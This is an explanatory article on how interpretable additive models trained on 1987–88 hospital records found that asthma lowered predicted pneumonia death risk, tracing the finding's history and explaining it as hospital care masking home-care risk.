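# The pneumonia-asthma finding in intelligible clinical risk models

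## Predicting pneumonia deaths with an additive model

Statistical models trained on American hospital records from 1987 and 1988 predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it. Researchers first noticed this in the mid-1990s, and the usual explanation is that hospitals treated asthma patients faster and more intensively, so more of them survived. In the best-known account, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the same records and found the same pattern, this time as a small graph that a doctor could read and alter.

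### The decision and the records

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia has to choose between admitting the patient to hospital and treating them at home. In the late 1980s, pneumonia affected more than 3 million people a year in the United States, and in 1987 it accounted for over 900,000 hospital admissions and more than 3 billion dollars in costs. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify as many patients as possible who could safely stay at home, partly to save money and partly because people with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable there. Caruana and colleagues add that hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems. A model built for this purpose uses a patient's findings to estimate their probability of death. Doctors would then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk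 ones as outpatients, so the worst mistake is a falsely low prediction for someone who needs hospital care.

The records came from MediQual, a firm that collected them to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Its trained staff read each chart and coded more than 250 items. Cooper and colleagues selected adults admitted from home or a nursing home with pneumonia as their main diagnosis on admission. They excluded people with HIV, transfers from other acute hospitals, and anyone hospitalized in the previous week. That left 14,199 inpatients from 78 hospitals in 23 states, whose stays ended between July 1987 and December 1988.

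Clinical experts picked 46 variables that they knew or suspected to have some bearing on death from pneumonia. Seventeen are measured quantities such as age, temperature and sodium level. Most of the rest are yes-or-no entries: asthma, cancer, confusion, fluid around the lung on an X-ray. (The 1997 and 2015 papers do not list quite the same set. The earlier one has systolic blood pressure where the later one has diastolic.)

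Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.86%) died in hospital within 60 days of admission. A patient who died a week after going home counts as a survivor, as does one who moved to another hospital.

Two other features of the data affect how to interpret any model trained on them. First, the database holds the most abnormal finding for each variable from the first 48 hours in hospital. This is more than a doctor knows when deciding whether to admit a patient, and some values may date from after treatment had begun. Second, MediQual stored a zero both when a value was normal and when the chart did not mention the item, so nobody working from the file can tell the two apart. For asthma, "no" therefore covers both patients whose doctor ruled it out and patients whose doctor wrote nothing about it.

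The dataset also contains only inpatients, so a model trained on it learns about the risk of death only from people who were getting hospital care.

### From log-odds to an additive model

An additive model predicts a patient's risk of death by summing contributions from factors such as age and cancer. It sums them as log-odds rather than probabilities, because a few large contributions could push a sum of probabilities above 1 or below 0. The odds of death are the probability of death *p* divided by the probability of survival 1 − *p*, and the log-odds, or risk score, is the natural logarithm of the odds. The score can take any value, positive or negative. A score of 0 means that death and survival are equally likely, while a score of −3 corresponds to a probability of death of about 4.7%, and +1 to about 73%.

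Logistic regression, the standard method in medical studies, sets this score equal to a weighted sum of the patient's variables:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and every other $\beta$ is the weight on one variable. The predicted probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$.

At a baseline risk of 10%, close to the death rate in these records, the odds of death are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111, and the log odds are −2.197. If one characteristic of the patient contributes −0.20, the log odds drop to −2.397, which corresponds to a risk of 8.3%. A contribution of −0.20 multiplies the odds by about 0.82 whatever the patient's starting risk, but the change in probability depends on that starting risk. The same contribution lowers a 50% risk to 45% and a 1% risk to about 0.8%.

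The weakness of logistic regression is that each weight draws a straight line. If the weight on age is positive, every extra year adds the same amount to the score, from 20 to 21 just as from 80 to 81. Medical experts on the pneumonia project worked around this by cutting age into ten bands (18–39, 40–54, 55–63 and so on up to 89 and over) and giving the model a yes-or-no variable for each. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the straight line with a curve that the data determine:

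$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Each function $f$ is a term of the model and depends on only one variable, so it can be drawn as a graph. In the 2015 pneumonia model, the age term is about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero around 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. If two patients differ only in age, one 86 and the other 40, their scores differ by 0.62, and the older patient has nearly twice the odds of dying. For a yes-or-no variable such as asthma, the term has just two values, one for patients with the condition and one for those without, much as in logistic regression.

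The curves follow the data closely, including oddities in how values were coded. Heart rate is the clearest example, since it is recorded as zero for 91% of patients. When Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) refitted the pneumonia records in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, they found no patients with a recorded rate between 38 and 125, the range that includes most people's heart rates. Patients with normal rates had been coded as zero. The refitted curve adds 0.22 to the risk score across that gap and gives −0.04 at zero. This does no harm as long as hospitals keep coding normal rates as zero, but if a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the patient's predicted risk would be falsely raised.

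What a GAM leaves out is any effect that depends on two variables together. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding a limited number of two-variable terms and called the result a GA2M:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A two-variable term can still be plotted as a heat map. One such term in the pneumonia model combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age in patients without cancer, as expected, but in patients with cancer it is highest in the youngest and declines with age, probably because cancers that begin in childhood differ from those that begin late in life. Adding separate terms for age and cancer could not reproduce this pattern.

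### Why every term averages zero

The formulas leave something undetermined. One could add 5 to the whole age curve, subtract 5 from the baseline, and every prediction would stay the same, yet the age graph would now look alarming at all ages. To rule this out, the fitting procedure shifts each term so that its average over the training patients is zero, and a single baseline brings the average predicted probability into line with the observed death rate. A value above zero then means more risk than average, and a value below zero means less. It also becomes possible to delete a term without dragging everybody's score up or down, a property that Caruana and colleagues rely on when they propose to remove terms that look wrong. (On the probability scale this holds only approximately, because the conversion from scores is not a straight line.)

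Centring has a small effect on the values shown for yes-or-no variables. Suppose a fraction *q* of patients have some condition and their scores are lower by *d* than those of patients without it. Because the scores must average zero, the graph shows −(1 − *q*)*d* for patients with the condition and +*qd* for the others. If one patient in ten has it and *d* is 0.20, the two values are −0.18 and +0.02. The −0.18 is the difference between patients with the condition and the average patient, while their full difference from patients without it is the gap between the two values, 0.20.

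### How the fitting works

Older additive models used splines, smooth curves with a penalty on wiggling, whereas the GA2M builds its curves out of very small decision trees. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke compared the available methods on a range of datasets in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012). They found that trees with only two to four end points, combined in the way described here, did best on most of the datasets.

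The procedure starts with every curve flat at zero. It takes the first variable, say age, and computes the gap between each patient's actual outcome and current predicted probability. It then fits a small tree to those gaps using age alone. The tree makes one to three cuts along the age axis and assigns a constant value to each segment. The procedure adds the tree to the age curve, recomputes the gaps, and repeats these steps for each remaining variable before returning to the first. In this method, called boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. Fitting stops when further rounds no longer improve predictions on patients held back for checking, and by then each curve has many small steps.

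The strict rotation is deliberate. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared it with a greedy version that always picks the most useful variable next. They found that the greedy version tends to give little or no weight to a variable when a stronger, correlated one carries the same information.

Single trees are unstable, so the method also uses bagging, which fits the model to many random samples of the training patients and averages the results. Caruana and colleagues used 100 samples. The spread of the 100 versions of each curve gives a rough idea of its reliability, and the published graphs show it as error bars of one standard deviation in each direction. The team calls these pseudo-error bars and chose the wider of two possible definitions because bagging is known to understate the uncertainty of complex models.

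The two-variable terms are added last. The 46 variables form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, too many to read, so Lou and colleagues keep the single-variable curves fixed and rank the pairs by how much of the remaining error each one can remove in a quick test. For each pair, the test makes one cut on each variable, which divides the patients into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries all positions of the two cuts and keeps the best. The researchers then use cross-validation, repeated checks on held-out portions of the training data, to choose how many pairs to keep. The pneumonia model keeps 10, for a total of 56 terms.

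### How accurate the model is

The 2015 comparison reports accuracy as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a model that ranks every patient who died above every survivor has an AUC of 1.

Caruana and colleagues trained each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352, the same split as in the 1997 study. Two of their models, random forests and LogitBoost, combine many decision trees without limiting each tree to one or two variables, so people can't read these models as a set of graphs.

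| Model | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model (GAM) | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.857 |

The readable models scored highest, though not by much. Out of 1,000 random pairs, the GA2M would put about 14 more in the right order than logistic regression does. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With roughly 480 deaths in the test set, a single AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.01 by the usual approximation. The uncertainty in a difference is smaller because all the models were tested on the same patients, but the ranking of models with similar scores is still not very reliable. The safer conclusion is that the GA2M was readable without being less accurate here. The table includes no neural network, although according to the text, earlier networks had beaten logistic regression on these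 records by about 0.02, which would put them level with the GA2M.

Most of the GA2M's gain over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the raw measurements with the experts' age bands and other predefined ranges, the model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

On the ten non-medical datasets in Lou and colleagues' 2013 tests, unrestricted random forests still had slightly lower error on average than the GA2M, and both had clearly lower error than the plain additive model. Lou's group suggest that the GA2M holds up because limited data are not enough to determine complicated functions of many variables, so the extra flexibility mostly adds noise. The pneumonia training set, with about ten thousand patients and about a thousand deaths, would count as limited data in this sense.

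AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. It stays the same if every predicted risk is twice what it should be, and it gives no extra weight to the patients a doctor might send home. Cooper and colleagues had used a measure closer to that decision, the share of deaths among the patients a model marks as likely survivors. With each of their eight methods, when the model marked about 30% of patients this way, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. For both measures, however, the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same sort of care. If care had made some group of patients look safe in the training data, it did so in the test data too, and a model that picked up the pattern would score better for it.

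## How the asthma pattern was found and what the records show

According to Caruana and colleagues, the Pittsburgh researchers learned of the asthma pattern from one of their less accurate programs, which wrote out its predictions as if-then rules. One rule linked asthma to a lower risk of death, a pattern that high test scores had not revealed. Caruana and colleagues published this account in 2015, about twenty years after the event. The project's own papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005 describe the data, the rule learner and the neural networks at length, but none includes the asthma rule, so parts of the story rest on memory rather than published results.

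### The project and its rule learner

The Cost-Effective Health Care project, at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, set out to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Its members were clinicians from a large study of pneumonia outcomes and machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wrote that the ideal tool would need only a few key findings and let a doctor work out the answer on paper. It also had to be very reliable when it favoured home treatment, with a death rate of only about 1% among the hospital patients it labelled low risk.

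The team's program, RL (Rule Learner), searched the training records for rules of the form "if these findings are present, predict this outcome". One printed example labels a patient low risk if they are under 23 and the oxygen pressure in their blood is above 47.5. Another labels a patient high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60. A second program, the Optimizer, then chose which of the many candidate rules to keep.

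The 1% requirement was harder to meet. Nearly 90% of the patients survived, so a program that aims for the most correct labels does well by calling almost everyone low risk. Ambrosino and colleagues dealt with this by making one kind of mistake more expensive than the other. Let *D* be the number of patients whom the rules label low risk but who died, *S* the number whom they label high risk but who survived, and *N* the number of patients. The Optimizer looked for the rules with the lowest average cost:

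$$\text{cost} = \frac{r \times D + S}{N}$$

The ratio *r* sets how many unnecessary "high risk" labels are as bad as one death among the patients labelled low risk. The team raised it in steps from 1 to 80 and chose a new set of rules each time. These are four of the results on the 4,352 test patients, 451 of whom died:

| Cost ratio *r* | Share labelled low risk | Deaths among them | Death rate among them | Correct labels overall |
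|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 422 | 9.8% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 88 | 3.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 34.9% | 15 | 1.0% | 44.6% |
| 80 | 6.6% | 1 | 0.3% | 16.9% |

With equal weights on the two kinds of error, the rules labeled nine out of ten patients correctly but missed almost every patient who died. With a weight ratio of 30, they mislabeled more than half the patients but met the clinicians' 1% target.

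The system would have weighed an asthma rule against any other rules that applied to the patient. When rules disagreed, the Optimizer added up the strengths of the rules for each label and chose the label with the larger sum. If no rule applied, or the sums were equal, it labelled the patient high risk. A patient therefore needed at least one low-risk rule to be labelled low risk, and an asthma rule could be that rule. The danger of wrongly labelling a patient low risk was greatest for asthma patients with few other abnormal findings, since fewer high-risk rules would apply to them.

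### Looking for the asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues give the rule in shorthand, "has asthma, therefore lower risk", and explain it as a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than in the general population. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among the variables they gave the program, but neither of their two example rules involves it. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues printed nearly the same two examples. By then the program had produced 738 rules, from which the Optimizer built six models of between 90 and 427 rules each. The models used 41 of the 46 variables on average, so asthma probably appeared in most of them. The papers print only two of these hundreds of rules, so the absence of the asthma rule is weak evidence that it never existed.

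The "lower risk" shorthand is probably a paraphrase, because RL's printed rules predict an outcome, such as survival, rather than compare a patient's risk with that of others. The difference matters because a rule reading "if asthma, predict survival" would be right for most asthma patients even if asthma had no bearing on death. Cooper and colleagues did account for the overall shares of survivors and deaths when they scored a rule's strength, which should have given some protection against rules that were right only because most patients survive.

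Caruana and colleagues say only that the rule came from "one of the pneumonia datasets", so it is also unclear which records produced it. Besides the MediQual file, the project had a second dataset, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. It covered 2,287 patients seen between October 1991 and March 1994 at five institutions in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia. Some had stayed at home and others had gone into hospital. The dataset was much richer than the MediQual file, with 158 clinical variables, including whether the patient had asthma and whether it had put them in intensive care in the past year.

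Neither asthma variable appears in the 35 final rules from this second dataset, which use 22 variables, or among the 102 variables in the logistic regression that the team trained on the same patients. There is good reason to expect a weaker asthma pattern here, because the models had to predict a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or an initial admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthma patient who went straight to intensive care with respiratory failure and recovered would count as having a dire outcome. If intensive care kept asthma patients alive, much of its benefit would not show up in this measure.

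The MediQual file is therefore the likelier origin, and it is the one in which the 2015 model found the pattern again.

The logistic regression could also provide written evidence of the pattern from the 1990s. According to Caruana and colleagues, that model also gave asthma a lower risk, which the researchers could correct by changing one negative weight to a positive one or to zero. The logistic regression in the 1997 comparison kept 20 of the 46 variables. Each had to be associated with death when tested alone and remain statistically significant alongside the others. The model also contained nine interactions between variables, none involving asthma. Cooper and colleagues do not discuss an asthma weight in their text, and for the coefficients they refer readers to a 1995 paper by Michael Fine, the project's clinical lead, and his co-workers. A negative asthma weight in that paper would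 be better evidence than any later recollection.

### How much accuracy was at stake

According to the 2015 account, the team gave up meaningful accuracy to have a model it could read. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one pneumonia dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the other.

The larger gap matches the 2005 study, where the best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. These scores are for predicting dire outcomes, not just death. Of the 686 test patients, 79 had a dire outcome and 34 died. The network used multitask learning, which means it was trained to predict related outcomes, such as length of stay and hospital costs, along with the main one. Those extra outcomes are unknown when a patient arrives, but using them in training helps the network distinguish moderately ill patients from very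 ill ones.

Much of the gap comes from a poor final result for logistic regression. Cooper and colleagues trained every model on growing numbers of patients:

| Training patients | Multitask network | Logistic regression | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
| 800 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| 1,200 | 0.866 | 0.828 | 0.823 |
| 1,601 | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.851 |

With 1,200 patients, the network outperformed logistic regression by 0.038. With 1,601, the gap grew to 0.089, almost entirely because logistic regression did worse. The 2005 authors suggest that the way they selected its variables may have caused this. On the full training set, the rule learner had just 35 rules and was only 0.012 behind the network, which was not a statistically significant difference. So for these patients, the team could have had a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy.

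The evidence for the gap of 0.02 on the MediQual records is weaker, because the 1997 paper gives no AUCs. Cooper and colleagues compared their eight methods by the death rate among the patients each method rated most likely to survive, at six cut-offs from 10% to 60% of patients. At every cut-off, the eight rates were within one percentage point of each other. But the rates were so low that one method could have had twice as many deaths as another and still been within a point of it.

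Even so, none of the comparisons with logistic regression was statistically significant. The team estimated that it would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to reliably show a difference between logistic regression and the other models. When they repeated the comparison on many random splits of the data, the neural network had lower error rates than a method that predicts from the most similar past patients, but they did not repeat it for logistic regression. These results are compatible with an advantage of 0.02 in AUC, since AUC covers the whole range of risk and the 1997 measure covers only the safer part. For the decision about whom to send home, though, the published results show no clear loss from choosing logistic regression over a neural network.

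### The decision against neural networks

The team hoped to run a clinical trial in which doctors would use predicted risk to decide whether to admit patients. The neural networks were the obvious candidates, but Caruana and colleagues write that the team rejected them as too risky. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had linked asthma to lower risk, the networks had "certainly" done so as well.

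The researchers could have kept the networks despite the asthma pattern by retraining them without asthma patients, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling every asthma patient as a death so that the model would treat them as high risk. But they worried that there might be similar patterns nobody had noticed. They gave the example that if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, a network might learn that pregnancy is protective and recommend sending them home. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead, because they could inspect and change its weights.

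This argument is weaker for simple patterns than for complicated ones. Even with a neural network, a researcher can change one yes-or-no variable from "no" to "yes" for every patient and see whether the predicted risks fall. Checking 46 variables this way would not take long, and it would probably have revealed a strong asthma effect. Caruana and colleagues do not mention whether anyone tried. The check is much harder for effects that depend on several variables at once, because there are many more combinations to test.

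The earlier papers support part of this account. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues called the "black-box nature" of neural networks a weakness, because it is hard to see what a trained network has learned or to add medical knowledge to it. But their stated reason for preferring simpler models was that doctors could use them on paper. One of their models needed only nine variables and ten numerical parameters, and they had made a first attempt at turning it into a paper guide. They discussed how a trial might work but did not mention having excluded any method from it.

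The 2005 paper is harder to reconcile with an earlier decision that the neural networks were unsafe. In it, Cooper, Caruana and colleagues estimated what would happen if doctors followed their best network. Of the 686 test patients, doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those had a dire outcome. The network would have sent 394 home, also with five dire outcomes, assuming that patients moved out of hospital would have fared no worse. Across all pneumonia patients in American emergency departments, the reduction in admissions would have saved about $1.48 billion a year at 1994 prices. The researchers call this estimate preliminary and ask for further validation. They name the lack of suitable electronic records as a practical obstacle, and expected such records to take another 10 to 15 years. They mention neither asthma nor the earlier decision.

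This is consistent with the 2015 account. A team can consider a network too risky for a trial in the 1990s and still publish an estimate of its possible benefits later, and a paper about predictive accuracy need not discuss earlier decisions. But it does mean that the evidence for the decision and the reason behind it comes from participants' memories. Caruana took part in the project, and the 2015 paper acknowledges help with the pneumonia data and model from Fine and Gregory Cooper, who led the 1997 and 2005 studies, so the story is unlikely to be invented. Its details are less reliable. For example, the 2015 paper describes Cost-Effective HealthCare as the project's funder, but in the 1990s that was the name of the project itself, which the National Science Foundation supported.

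### The pattern returns in the GA2M

The 2015 model is the best-documented part of the case. Caruana and colleagues trained their GA2M on the MediQual records and published the graph of its asthma term, which gives patients with asthma a lower risk score than patients without it. The pattern is therefore in the data, regardless of what happened in the 1990s. They propose either deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the score.

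The same model also gave lower risk scores to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain (the 1997 paper calls this variable pleuritic chest pain). Nobody had noticed these two patterns in the original project. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so people could not have found that pattern by reading its rules. The 2015 authors suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but would edit the two terms only if further investigation supported this.

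They are less cautious about asthma, writing that patients with a history of it "usually" went directly to intensive care, and that the treatment worked so well that it brought their risk below that of other patients. The paper has no treatment data to support this. Its 46 variables record whether a patient came through the emergency room or from a nursing home, but not whether they went to intensive care, how soon they received antibiotics, or what other treatment they had. The paper also cites no study of how hospitals treated asthma patients with pneumonia. The model shows that asthma patients in these records died less often than otherwise similar patients, but the explanation came from doctors' general knowledge.

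### How the story changed in retelling

Caruana told the story again in two talks in 2017. The abstract of the first, in February, has the fullest account of the discovery. The rule learner came up with the asthma rule "one night", and the researchers asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors thought it over and said that it was probably a true pattern. The slides for the second talk, Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, are from August. The three versions differ on several points:

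| | Caruana and colleagues, 2015 | Caruana, February 2017 | Caruana, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care of asthma patients | "usually" directly to intensive care | "probably" admitted at once, "possibly even" to intensive care | "often" to intensive care |
| Asthma patients seek care sooner | not mentioned | yes | yes |
| The neural network learned it too | "certainly" | "pretty sure" | "probably" |
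| Other conditions with lower risk | chronic lung disease, chest pain | heart disease, chest pain | heart disease, chest pain |

The February 2017 wording is the most plausible record of what the doctors said, since they were offering an explanation at a meeting, not reporting figures. The research paper gives the most confident version. None of the three versions supports a stronger claim, such as that all asthma patients received aggressive treatment or that a hospital deployed the model and harmed people. Caruana says in both talks that the team never deployed the neural network.

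The 2017 versions add a second cause. People with asthma may watch their breathing more closely and so see a doctor at an earlier stage of the illness. This could lower their death rate even if hospitals treated them like everyone else. The change from chronic lung disease to heart disease is harder to explain. The 2015 paper makes no such claim about heart disease, and the 2017 talks omit lung disease without giving a reason.

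### What the discovery depended on

Five circumstances made it possible for people to find the asthma pattern and recognize it as a problem.

Asthma was a separate input variable. The MediQual file also contains a count of how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, each patient had. If the researchers had kept only that count, no model could have given asthma its own effect. Pregnancy, which the 2015 paper uses as an example of a hidden danger, is not among the 46 variables. A model might still have picked up some of its effect through age and sex, but it would have had no pregnancy term for anyone to question.

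The asthma input also had a name that doctors understood. In the 1997 neural network, asthma was one of 63 inputs to eight internal units, each of which added up all the inputs with different weights. Those units had no medical names, and a doctor could have said little about their weights.

The rule was the opposite of what readers expected. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk in someone with pneumonia, and Caruana remarks that nobody needs medical training to find the rule odd. A pattern that exaggerated a real danger, or made a mild condition look slightly safer than it is, would have stood out less.

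The GA2M and the rule sets were also small enough for people to read. The GA2M has 56 terms, and its developers would want to show users all of them. The 1997 rule sets were longer, with 204 rules on average, but each rule typically had only two or three conditions. The neural network had about 600 weights, none of which meant much on its own.

The doctors also suggested that good care explained the asthma patients' low death rate, so the researchers could see why the rule was true of the records but dangerous for deciding whom to send home. A strange pattern is harder to act on when its cause is unclear. For example, the 2015 model shows a jump in risk at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the jump is an artifact of the model, and they suggest training on other samples to see if it persists.

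## What the asthma term measures

If the doctors were right about the care, the low death rate of asthma patients already includes the benefit of being in hospital, and a patient sent home would lose that benefit.

### Usual-care risk and home-care risk

Usual-care risk is a patient's probability of death under the care such patients actually received. Home-care risk is the probability that the same patient would die if sent home without hospital treatment. The admission decision depends on home-care risk. Every patient in the MediQual file was hospitalized, so a model trained on it can only estimate usual-care risk.

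Usual-care risk is an average over the treatments that similar patients got. Let *x* stand for a patient's findings and *a* for a type of care, such as an ordinary ward or intensive care. Then

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid a, x)$$

Here $P(a \mid x)$ is the share of patients with findings *x* who got care *a*, and $P(\text{death} \mid a, x)$ is the death rate among those patients. The pneumonia models had no treatment variable, so they estimated the sum without estimating these probabilities separately. If hospitals change whom they send to intensive care, the sum changes, even if the disease and the treatments stay the same.

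*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2025) calls such predictions risks "under current care" and uses the asthma case as a warning. A patient with a low risk under current care may still need the same treatment, because the treatment may be why the risk is low. A high risk does not show that more aggressive treatment would help, because the model does not predict outcomes under that treatment. The paper adds that "current care" is often poorly defined. In the pneumonia data, it is whatever care 78 hospitals gave in 1987 and 1988.

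### The assumption behind the pneumonia models

The Pittsburgh team knew that the two risks could differ, and in 1995 Ambrosino and colleagues listed this as the first limitation of their study. They wrote that using any model trained on the file meant assuming that inpatients with a very low death rate would not die more often as outpatients. They also had to assume that patients at low risk of death would do well in other ways, such as getting over their symptoms and returning to their usual activities. Because the file held only inpatients, they named their two labels "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "outpatient" and "admit".

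Two years later, Cooper and colleagues stated a slightly weaker form of the assumption, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low, though possibly somewhat higher, probability of death at home. They relied on this assumption because the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, which they considered unethical. Such a trial would probably send home some severely ill patients whom doctors would otherwise have admitted and who would have done better in hospital.

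Both papers described plans for further work with the project's second dataset, which included outpatients. Cooper and colleagues intended to use it for models that account for where each patient was treated. But the team's 2005 estimate of its neural network's benefits relied on the 1995 assumption.

### Treatment as a mediator

In the usual explanation of the asthma pattern, intensive care is a mediator, a variable on the path from a cause to its effect. A doctor sees a history of asthma and orders intensive care, which prevents a death. Writers often call this confounding by treatment, but the term is imprecise because a confounder is a common cause of the two things under study. Smoking would be a confounder if it made people more likely both to have asthma and to die of pneumonia.

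A model that leaves out a confounder gives a wrong estimate of asthma's effect, but one that leaves out a mediator can still estimate the total effect correctly. The total effect covers everything that follows from having asthma, including how doctors respond to it. Under the care of the late 1980s, it may have been a lower risk of death. Triage decisions require the effect of asthma with hospital care withheld. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect because it holds the mediator, here hospital care, at one chosen value.

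The doctor needs to know a patient's risk if treated at home, but doesn't need to know how much of that risk asthma causes. Asthma could be just a marker of some other weakness and still be a useful variable in a model of home-care risk.

The asthma term is only roughly a total effect, because the model also contains variables that asthma can change, such as wheezing and blood oxygen. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a similar problem in a study of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults. That study's model gave current smokers a lower risk of death than non-smokers. The researchers who built it had warned against reading it causally, but policy-makers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies.

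The smoking result probably arose partly because the model included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. With respiratory disease held fixed, the smoking term left out the harm that smoking does by causing it. An unmeasured factor, such as a genetic weakness, may also have caused both respiratory disease and death from Covid-19. Non-smokers with respiratory disease would then be more likely to have that weakness than smokers with the same disease, which would make smokers look safer by comparison. Statisticians call respiratory disease a collider here because smoking and the unmeasured factor both cause it, and they call the resulting false association collider bias.

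The same could happen with asthma and blood oxygen. Among pneumonia patients with equally low oxygen, asthma may cause part of the drop in those who have it, so their pneumonia may be less severe than that of the other patients. The asthma term could then be negative even if every patient got identical care. The records do not show how much of the pattern, if any, this explains.

### A worked example

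Effective care can reverse the sign of the asthma term. Suppose two groups of pneumonia patients are alike except that one has asthma. If they stayed at home, 25% of the asthma patients and 16% of the others would die. Ward care multiplies the risk by 0.8, and intensive care multiplies it by 0.3. Doctors send 80% of the asthma patients to intensive care but only 10% of the others, and everyone else goes to a ward. With this care, 10% of the asthma patients die, compared with 12% of the others.

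| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Home-care risk | 25% | 16% |
| Share in intensive care | 80% | 10% |
| Death rate in intensive care | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Death rate on the ward | 20% | 12.8% |
| Usual-care risk | 10% | 12% |

The 10% in the last row is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 20%, and the 12% is 0.1 × 4.8% + 0.9 × 12.8%. Asthma patients therefore die less often in the hospital's records. Their odds of death are 0.10/0.90, against 0.12/0.88 for the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.81 and a difference in log-odds of −0.20. A model that learned −0.20 from these records would have made no statistical mistake. At home, however, the odds ratio would be 1.75, a difference in log-odds of +0.56.

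The sign of the asthma term depends on what share of asthma patients get intensive care. If doctors sent only half of them there, their risk under usual care would be 13.75%, compared with 12% for other patients. The two risks are equal when the share is 64%. A hospital could therefore turn the term from negative to positive by sending a smaller share of asthma patients to intensive care, even if asthma's effect on the lungs stayed the same.

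The model's predictions are also too low for patients without asthma. It predicts a 12% risk of death for them, but 16% would die at home. Suppose a hospital sends home 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have asthma. The model predicts 10 deaths among the patients with asthma and 108 among the others, when 25 and 144 would actually die. The error per person is much larger for patients with asthma, but 36 of the 51 unexpected deaths are among patients without it, and correcting the asthma term would not help predict those.

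No sensible triage rule would send everyone home, so the relevant patients are those at the low end of the risk scale, where the clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1%. If care changed risk by the same multipliers there, a predicted risk of 1% would mean a home-care risk of 2.5% for a patient with asthma and 1.3% for one without. Both increases violate the 1995 version of the assumption, which allowed none. A rise to 1.3% might be compatible with the 1997 version, but 2.5% is hard to call "very low" when the target was 1%.

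In the example, hospital care multiplies risk by 0.40 on average for asthma patients and by 0.75 for the others. This difference reverses the order of the two groups in the model's ranking, and no single cut-off can correct that. If care had cut everyone's risk by the same factor, the model would still have ranked patients correctly, and a stricter cut-off could have made up for the low predictions.

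### A question the model could not answer

In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) attribute the fault to how people meant to use the model. The pneumonia researchers had data on how likely patients were to survive with usual inpatient care, but wanted to know how likely they were to survive at home without it. Lasko's group classes this as "application to the wrong question" and lists it with overfitting and leaked information among the errors that researchers can control, separately from real differences between hospitals.

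Lasko's group also argue that the 2015 paper, having found a group of patients for whom the 1997 assumption failed, should have pointed out that the model was estimating the wrong quantity instead of changing the asthma term by hand. They also criticize later writers who cited only the 2015 paper and blamed machine learning for missing the clinical context. Others blamed a distorted distribution of data. Lasko's group accept that the data were distorted relative to the home-care question, but don't regard this as the core problem.

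The worked example supports their main point. The numbers the model learns are all correct for hospital care, but its predictions are all too low for home care. Editing one term leaves the baseline and all the other terms on the usual-care scale.

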